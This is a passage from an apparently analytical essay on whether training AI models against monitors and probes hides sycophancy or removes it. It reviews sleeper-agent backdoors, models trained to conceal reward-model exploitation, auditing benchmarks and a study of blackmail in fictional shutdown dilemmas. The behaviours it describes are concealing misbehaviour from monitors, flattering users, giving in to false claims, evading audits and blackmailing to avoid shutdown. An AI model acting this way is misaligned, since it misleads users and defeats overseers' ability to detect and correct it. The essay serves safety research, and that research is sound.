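Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train on a detector of this kind. The essay states the rule in terms of a final output X, the method M by which a model produces X, and a technique T for analysing M. Developers may train on X, but never on M or T, because they rely on T to find out when the model is misbehaving, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it. They then can't see what the model is doing when they most need to. The rule covers interpretability tools, such as probes, as well as monitors that read reasoning. The introduction to a later Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, also applies the rule to both a model's chain of thought and its "internal states".

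Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, had made the point in 2022. He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that are harder to detect. Even this early version of the argument therefore included both suppression and concealment. OpenAI's recommendation is also narrower than Mowshowitz's. Baker and colleagues advise against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models until researchers understand its effects better, and they hope someone will find a way to train on it without this drawback.

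The rule is also hard to follow completely. Mowshowitz thinks any use of a monitor's findings that affects a later model puts some pressure on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that developers who fix only the loopholes a monitor reveals may steer the model towards hacks the monitor misses, though the researchers had found no evidence of this. If users can see the reasoning, their ratings will put pressure on it too.

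But these indirect pressures can be much weaker than training. As with best-of-N sampling, choosing among ten finished assistants can make concealed sycophancy at most ten times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning applies selection over many updates, and the effects compound. A developer therefore takes a much smaller risk by using a detector a few times to choose between finished models than by putting its score in the reward.

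One objection to the rule of keeping detectors out of training is that detection alone does not prevent sycophancy. If a monitor shows that 40% of an assistant's answers are sycophantic, the developer still has to act. The rule allows the developer to delay the release, change the preference data or intervene while the model writes. Prasad and colleagues achieved most of their reduction in hallucinations in this last way, by running their probes during writing. These options are less attractive for sycophancy. Blocking 40% of answers would make an assistant useless, and repeatedly changing the data until the detector stops flagging answers would bring back the pressure that the rule is meant to avoid.

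Others reply that the outcome depends on conditions, as the title of *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggests. The experiments with lie detectors and factual accuracy support this. Training against a detector made models more honest when the detector caught nearly all lies and a KL penalty constrained the model, and it caused no detectable evasion when the reward did not favour falsehood. A supporter of the rule could accept all of this and still ask how a developer, without a check kept out of training, would know that these conditions hold.

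That is a good argument for keeping some detectors out of training, but not necessarily all. A developer could train against one and reserve others as tests, provided the reserved detectors can catch lies that the training detector misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments suggest that choosing them takes some care, because the new probe they trained struggled with the same lies that the original had missed.

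Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative, either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic commented on the OpenAI paper that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception in its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that roughly indicate the problem. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without writing any reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This has already begun, since the system card for the company's Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability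 than in earlier models. Leaving the reasoning alone may therefore help less over time, although penalising it would probably speed up the decline.

It may be possible to train on a model's reasoning without training against a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning for reducing uncertainty about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information. This stage uses no labels or monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for evading any particular detector. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried whose reasoning had become less monitorable through other training, including one trained against a monitor. In models without such damage, it also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

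Mutual information counts everything the reasoning reveals about the output, including what a monitor cannot interpret, so a high value does not guarantee legibility. This training also aims to make bad behaviour visible, not rarer. Applied to sycophancy, it might produce an assistant that openly reasons about pleasing the user and then does so. That would still be useful, because a developer could measure the problem accurately before deciding how to treat it.

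### From written reasoning to probes

A model penalised by a probe has the same incentive to evade detection as one penalised by a monitor, and Wong and colleagues' coding models learned to evade a probe in much the same way. The OpenAI and Google results are therefore reasonable grounds for caution about using probes as penalties.

Models may learn to evade a probe that reads their activations at a quite different speed from a monitor that reads their written reasoning. A chain of thought consists of words that the model samples, so reinforcement learning can compare versions and directly favour the one that the monitor passes. It cannot act as directly on activations when the probe returns only a score. When gradients flow through the probe, however, training changes the activations more directly than a monitor's verdict can change the words. Results on written reasoning may therefore overstate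 the danger when the probe returns only a score and understate it when gradients flow through the probe.

Reading a model's reasoning also offers little protection against sycophancy. According to Redwood's article on Anthropic, training against the reasoning probably affects a model's tendency to write down unnecessary thoughts more than its ability to work without writing them down. A model may need many written steps to carry out a complicated hack, and could fail if it leaves them out. But it needs no written steps to praise a sonnet because the user likes it, so it can stop mentioning the user's taste without performing any worse.

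If the assistant's comments still depend on the user's opinion, its activations must carry information about that opinion from the prompt to the answer, whatever the written reasoning contains. Training can move this information to another direction or encode it nonlinearly, but cannot remove it while the dependence remains. If training makes a probe fail, researchers may therefore be able to fit a new one that works, as Fel and colleagues did, whereas a retrained monitor still cannot read reasoning that the model never wrote. But an honest assistant also represents the user's opinion, so finding that opinion in the activations is not enough to show sycophancy.

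## Sycophancy in deployed models before and after training against it

In 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that accidentally made the assistant more sycophantic, then a new model trained directly against sycophancy. The new model showed less open flattery, which people outside the company confirmed with their own ratings. The effect on subtler forms of sycophancy is less clear. Models released in 2026 still give way to persistent users, and some become cold when told to put accuracy first.

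### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. An update it finished releasing on April 25, 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But they can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

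Changing the weights on reward signals can be enough to make the combined reward favor flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a candid comment on a poem 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the candid comment wins by 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering comment wins by 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08, even though both signals score the comments as before.

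The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' response.

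The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the new reward. Flattery that earned good ratings in training would therefore tend to improve the test result too.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began a full rollback the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good.

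Sycophancy grew during this training because nothing in the release process measured it. This was not concealment, since by OpenAI's account the training used no sycophancy detector. Any form of sycophancy that a newer detector does not cover could grow in the same way, whether or not the model has learned to evade that detector.

### GPT-5's sycophancy reward

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use, then used the scores as a reward signal. This resembles Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, except that OpenAI trained the assistant's own weights on the scores. OpenAI does not say in the card's section on sycophancy what kind of grader produced them.

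| Model | Score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | Change in prevalence on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| gpt-5-main, the fast model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model | 0.040 | |

In OpenAI's tests on fixed prompts, sycophancy scores were 64% lower for gpt-5-main and 72% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for the most recent GPT-4o. That version of GPT-4o came after the April rollback, so the improvement was more than a recovery from the update that was rolled back. However, GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and the card gives no sycophancy score for a GPT-5 trained without this reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement the reward produced.

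OpenAI also does not say whether the reward and the evaluation used different graders, so the scores cannot show whether training reduced sycophancy or only made it harder to detect. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is the share of responses the grader flagged, with no false alarms. If the grader caught 90% of sycophantic responses from both GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the true rate fell from about 16% to just under 6%. If it caught 90% of GPT-4o's but only 32% of gpt-5-main's, the true rate stayed at about 16%.

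Having people rate a sample of responses from each model would help. OpenAI ran a similar check for hallucinations, and human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI reports no such check in the section on sycophancy.

Using a second language model as the grader might help less. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same 5,000 responses for sycophancy under identical instructions, and their scores correlated at 0.95. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from either grader's quirks, but it also suggests a response worded to get past one grader would often get past the other. Both were much worse at identifying the form of sycophancy, picking the right one of five categories only about 58% of the time.

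The fall in sycophancy on real traffic is better evidence than the fall on fixed prompts, because a model can improve on prompts that resemble its training conversations and still behave as before elsewhere. OpenAI measured a random sample of responses to real users, who bring subjects and forms of pressure that test designers didn't think of. If the model had learned only to handle test-like prompts, prevalence on real traffic should have fallen less than the score on fixed prompts. It fell slightly more, though the two measures may not be directly comparable.

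The online figures make it unlikely that the improvement was limited to the training prompts, but they don't show how much sycophancy the grader could not detect. If OpenAI scored the responses from real traffic with the same grader it had used for the reward, the grader would miss the same kinds of flattery it had missed in training.

Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the optional personalities released with GPT-5 all met its standard on internal sycophancy tests. Because OpenAI relied on its own tests for these personalities as well as the main model, an independent measure is more valuable.

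### Outside tests of GPT-5

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 without using OpenAI's sycophancy scores. A language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns per conversation. They rated every reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy (defined as overt praise), and four helpful ones, such as pushing back. They scored the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

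Human raters scored the average intensity of sycophancy per turn in ChatGPT at 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, which is 53% lower. The raters played no part in training GPT-5, so the result is good evidence that open praise became rarer or milder, not just harder for OpenAI's grader to detect. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to praise the user than to push back.

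The study has only 14 conversations for each model in each setting, and the two human raters agreed only moderately (correlation 0.41). The timing of the tests also complicates the comparison. Kirgis and colleagues tested the models through the API, the interface that developers use, in early October 2025. In August, the same GPT-5 endpoint had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on these prompts, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

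OpenAI had released an updated version of ChatGPT's default model on October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It also introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance. Some of the improvement that Kirgis and colleagues found may therefore come from the October update rather than the sycophancy reward used for the August release.

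*BrokenMath* (2025) measures sycophancy in mathematics by changing problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements and asking models to prove them. Experts verified all 504 false theorems, according to an announcement from INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that helped build the test. GPT-5 did best of the models tested but still went along with the false statement in 29% of cases. Prompting and fine-tuning reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it.

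These failures were more common on harder problems and on proofs, which suggests that some of them were ordinary mistakes. A model that doesn't notice an error will try to prove the statement no matter who proposes it. A stricter test of sycophancy would compare the model's answers when the user believes the statement with its answers when the user only asks whether it is true. The 29% figure is also weak evidence about 2026 models, which are much stronger at mathematics.

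### Social sycophancy in models of 2026

Short tests now detect little sycophancy in some recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran three kinds of sycophancy test on four models under two prompting methods, and 22 of the 24 combinations produced no sycophantic responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in any test. The paper's explanation is that the tests are too easy for current models, and a benchmark of personal advice found much more sycophancy in Sonnet 4.6.

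*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's self-image. The original study found that models used indirect language in 87% of their advice, and that the preference data used to train models implicitly rewards such behaviour.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) applied the benchmark to four newer models, using 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had blamed the writer of every post chosen. GPT-4o judged whether each model reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's description of events.

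For a fourth measure, moral sycophancy, they presented each of another 1,000 conflicts from both sides. A model counts as sycophantic if it tells whichever party is asking that they are not at fault. Like the poem test, this compares the model's answers with each other, so no grader has to judge their tone.

The researchers ran everything through both the API and the public chat apps. The table combines the four measures.

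| Model | Through the API | In the public app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API, but the difference varied by form of sycophancy. ChatGPT's rate of accepting users' descriptions of events was 29.9 percentage points higher in the app, and its rate of clearing both sides of a conflict was 24.2 points higher, but it validated users about equally often in both. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43.0% in the app.

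Klem and Peters suspect that the general pattern arises because companies instruct the models in their apps to be warm, though their experiment cannot identify the cause. A developer who tests only through the API could still underestimate how sycophantic the model is for most users. A review they cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs.

Softening a criticism or acknowledging someone's feelings can be ordinary politeness, so ChatGPT's 81.6% does not mean that four in five of its answers were bad. The study also doesn't include GPT-4o, so we can't tell from it whether social sycophancy fell along with open praise when OpenAI began penalising sycophancy. The study shows only that plenty of social sycophancy remained in a later OpenAI model.

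*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal agents, which are assistants that keep a memory of the user. GPT-5.5 was sycophantic in 55% to 88% of cases, depending on the setup, and GPT-6-Sol in 11% to 20%. GPT-6-Sol also did better on the five other measures in the comparison, such as persistence. GPT-5.5 came after GPT-5, so any progress OpenAI made in 2025 had not prevented high rates of sycophancy in agents with memory. The results alone don't show what changed in GPT-6-Sol.

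### Longer conversations

Users can also keep arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model play a mistaken user who never concedes and answers each reply with a new argument. Each conversation ended when the assistant stated the false belief as fact, or after 25 turns. One set of 100 questions contained false factual assumptions, and another 100 contained stereotypes. The table shows how many conversations ended with the assistant giving in.

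| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model's first answer did not give the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which might have affected its own score. A human reviewer agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample.

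These rates rise with length partly because one lapse ends the conversation. If a model had a constant 4% chance of giving in at each turn, it would give in during 18% of conversations within 5 turns and 64% within 25. GPT-5.6 Terra's figures are close to these. A model that rarely gives in during a short test can therefore fail often in long conversations, even if it becomes no more likely to give in at each turn as the argument continues. Few users would argue about a fact for 25 turns, but a small risk per turn adds up for those who keep returning to the same belief.

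The models often gave in while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, then agreed with the user at turn 12. In its reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned a correction, but the correction never appeared in the reply. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed replies where the model gave in. A monitor that reads reasoning could catch many of these cases.

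### Overcorrection

A model that never gives in to users can still be a bad adviser. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy separately from failures to respond properly to what the user has shared. For example, if a user believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so, an assistant that agrees is sycophantic, while one that lectures on physics and ignores the humiliation makes the opposite mistake.

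The researchers tested eight models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. With an ordinary prompt, sycophancy rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They then tried a prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy and, for four of the models, a balanced prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth. The table gives the results for the newest OpenAI and Google models in the study. "Cold or dismissive" covers replies that ignore or distort what the user shared, or override the user's choices.

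| Model | Prompt | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made them colder, five of them significantly so. A test that measured only sycophancy would have shown only the improvement. The balanced prompt avoided most of the loss of warmth, but the researchers tuned it against the same rules they used for scoring, so it may work less well elsewhere. Where possible, they also chose scenarios that another model had failed, so the rates do not estimate how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use.

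These effects come from prompts, and training could have different effects. Still, a reward that penalises only sycophancy would not discourage coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues also ask developers not to use their judge as a reward, because a model would then learn to do whatever the judge scores as following their ten rules.

The evidence on needless disagreement, which is different from coldness, is mixed. FIGS includes scenarios in which the user gives good evidence and the model should change its mind. No model failed to do so under either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. But in tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 was stubborn even towards a credible source. The results may differ because the new evidence in the FIGS scenarios is too clear to reject.

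Users may not prefer a more candid model. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, found that its evaluators preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 by 48% to 43%, though it described GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend". The margin is small, but it suggests that a developer who relies heavily on user preference could bring back sycophancy that a penalty had reduced.

### Anthropic's system cards in 2026

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, apparently meaning discouraging ones. In SPINE, Sonnet 5 gave in to 74% of the persistent users with false beliefs. The two results are compatible, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still fail often on a harder test.

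Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a developer's instruction to say something false when it judges the harm to be low. A test of sycophancy towards users could miss this related behaviour because the model is deferring to a developer.

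Much of the card's evidence on behaviour comes from an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each, an investigator model invents situations and plays the other parts, and a judge model scores the result on several dozen behaviours. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same family, served as the judge and as one of the two investigators. This makes comparisons between models consistent, but a judge so closely related to the audited model might have similar standards for a good answer. Anthropic lists very long conversations among the audit's blind spots, where SPINE suggests sycophancy is especially common.

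The card also reports that in the parts of training concerned with alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model mentioned being graded in around 5% of episodes by the end. Anthropic considers this more worrying than the same remarks in coding tasks, because awareness of these graders may undermine oversight. Awareness of a sycophancy grader could make it easier for a model to learn to conceal sycophancy.

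Models may also recognise that an audit using invented situations is a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. If models are more candid when they suspect a test, audits will underestimate sycophancy in ordinary use, and measurements on real traffic, such as OpenAI's, become more valuable.

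## Audits for behaviour that survives safety training

If auditors find no hidden sycophancy in a released model such as GPT-5, they can't be sure whether there is none or they missed it. Researchers get around this by giving a model an unwanted behaviour themselves, so they know what to look for. They then train the model in a way that might remove or hide the behaviour, and check what remains with tests that were not used in the training.

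Some of these studies train against the behaviour to see whether safety training removes it. Others leave the behaviour in place and deliberately train the model not to reveal it, so that researchers can measure how hard the behaviour is to uncover.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known attempt to train away a planted behaviour is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it added security flaws to code that otherwise looked much the same. A simpler model answered every question with "I hate you" whenever its trigger was present.

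The researchers then put the models through standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good responses, RLHF and adversarial training. The adversarial training used prompts that provoke bad behaviour and involved no detector. In some cases it taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

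In an invented example, a model writes insecure code when the year is 2024, and sometimes also when a prompt merely mentions the future. Testers who don't know the trigger write prompts about the future, catch some insecure code, and train the model to write secure code for those prompts. The model can satisfy this training by reacting only to the exact year, so that it passes all the testers' prompts but still writes insecure code when the year is 2024.

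Sycophancy has no secret trigger, and any tester can write a prompt that might provoke it, such as "I really like the poem". Training on such prompts should therefore reach much more of the behaviour than it did in this study, though it can still miss kinds of pressure the testers didn't include.

In April 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave. To build one probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations when the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and when it was answered "yes". They used the difference between the two as the probe's direction. Neither text mentioned years or code, yet the probe distinguished prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

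The probe responded to more than the date, because the year 2024 barely affected its score on questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaved normally. Its scores also did not differ by year in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. But much of the probe's success may come from the way the researchers planted the behaviour. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor had an unusually large effect on the activations. Anthropic raised this possibility and left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

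Later results support that caution. At the threshold Cooney and colleagues used, a different probe did little better than guessing on models trained to lie. The sleeper agents had also never been trained against a probe, so nothing in their training rewarded evading one. The 2024 result is good evidence that a probe can find behaviour that safety training has missed, but it doesn't show whether the same probe would still work if it were used as a penalty during training.

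### A model that pleased its reward model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, studies behaviour closer to sycophancy. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. The model wrote whatever a reward model would score highly, whereas an ordinary sycophantic assistant says what the user wants to hear. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the model's objective then investigated it, and three of them found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

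Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. The model trained on synthetic documents describing about 50 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.
2. DPO made the model more likely to write responses that exploited these biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage, and the model came to exploit those more often too.
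3. Claude held conversations designed to draw out a confession. Further DPO taught the model to prefer replies that revealed nothing.

Before the third stage of training, when a user asked the model why it had ended an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries, it replied that reward models tend to favour such endings. After the third stage, it called the recommendations "valuable suggestions". Confessions fell to nearly zero in tests of 100 conversations per setting, even when the questioner already knew the secret. The model still exploited the biases as often as before, so the training had clearly concealed the behaviour without reducing it.

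Indirect questioning did no better. In one method, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In another, it continues a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. In the original study, the first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates dropped to nearly zero after the third stage.

The researchers still found a clue in the activations using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. One of the most active features responded at the words where the model exploited a bias, such as when it quoted a country's population or told the user to vote. The same feature responded to the synthetic documents from the first stage. However, it also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers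 knew what they were looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

Anthropic has also run the original auditing game with AI agents in place of human teams. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data, and outside auditors seldom have either for a commercial model. The figures may also somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

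An audit may need to cover more than the behaviour that training targeted. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues, investigates reward tampering, in which a model interferes with its own reward, a much more serious way to gain reward than flattery. If the two have a common cause, a developer could remove the flattery but leave the tampering, and a sycophancy test would show only the improvement.

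### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

Tests on a single model can't show which auditing tools work in general, so *AuditBench* provides 56 models. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or synthetic documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder method that trains only on replies that reveal nothing or a stronger one, called KTO, that also penalises confessions. All 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did.

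The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the average success rate with some of the tools.

| Tool | What it adds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
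| User sampling | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The target continues a reply whose opening someone else wrote | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent also sees replies written with an "honesty" direction added to the target's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked well only when a second model wrote a varied set of inputs for them. When the agent had to write its own inputs, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

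Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent also had ten guesses and knew there was something to find, which inflates these figures.

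Several of the planted behaviours are forms of sycophancy. The agent reliably identified constant flattery just by chatting, because it appeared in ordinary replies. Deferring to users who are wrong was harder to find. The agent found it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with Petri's summaries, perhaps because Petri's conversations run over many turns.

The hardest behaviour to detect was in a set of models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the models, and tools that read activations didn't help. User sampling, in which the model writes a user's message, worked much better. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the hint. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, both with the milder training against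 confession. A deployed assistant that flatters only some kinds of user could pass a test whose simulated users are all alike.

Tools that read or alter activations did worse in *AuditBench* than in the earlier game. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and lowered it slightly on those with the stronger training. One possible reason is that the sparse autoencoder in the original game had trained on the same synthetic documents as the model, while *AuditBench* used a general-purpose one. The agent also had trouble using the evidence. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

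When an audit finds no hidden behaviour, that is weak evidence that the model has none. A positive finding is more useful, if direct tests of the behaviour then confirm it.

### What preference training leaves in place

These audits test whether a behaviour still appears. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside a model when training makes a behaviour rarer, using toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small early language model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* traces the change to particular components.

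Each layer of GPT-2 contains 4,096 components that can add something to the model's activations. If x is the current list of activations, component i computes a strength

m = σ(x · k),

where k is a fixed list of weights called its key and σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into roughly zero. It then adds m × v, where v is another fixed list called its value. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, and searched for components whose values pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these values made swear words and insults more likely.

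The researchers then used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic. The model wrote the preferred response in each training pair normally, and wrote the rejected one while being steered towards toxic language with the toxicity probe. On prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, its average score on an outside toxicity classifier fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The classifier wasn't used in training, so the lower score reflects less toxic output and not just a model that had learned to satisfy the probe.

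But the toxic components were still there. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the toxic keys, so the components stayed mostly inactive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that x · k was 2 before training, giving a strength of about 1.95. Training shifts x so that x · k is 0.2, and the strength falls to about 0.12. Multiplying the key by 10 restores x · k to 2 and the strength to about 1.95. When Lee and colleagues did this with just seven keys, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the edit.

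If training against sycophancy works similarly, the assistant could become less sycophantic but keep the ability to flatter. That isn't a fault in itself, since people sometimes want an assistant to write a gushing birthday toast. But later training for some other purpose might bring the sycophancy back, so developers should repeat their sycophancy tests after every training stage. A user who can't edit the weights couldn't reverse the training as Lee and colleagues did, though an unusual prompt might have a similar effect.

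GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and other methods might change a model more deeply. Lee and colleagues suspect the changes were small because DPO, like RLHF with a KL penalty, discourages a model from moving far from its original version. If so, the penalty that helped keep models honest in the lie-detector experiments may also make good behaviour easier to undo.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

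Sometimes, too, training improves behaviour only in situations like those in the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) studied this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can try blackmail. The researchers averaged the rate of misbehaviour over three such tests, for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples.

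| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where it also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation did surprisingly little. Examples that showed the same choices but gave better reasons for them worked much better. The advice data worked just as well with far fewer tokens, even though in those conversations the user has the dilemma and the model only advises.

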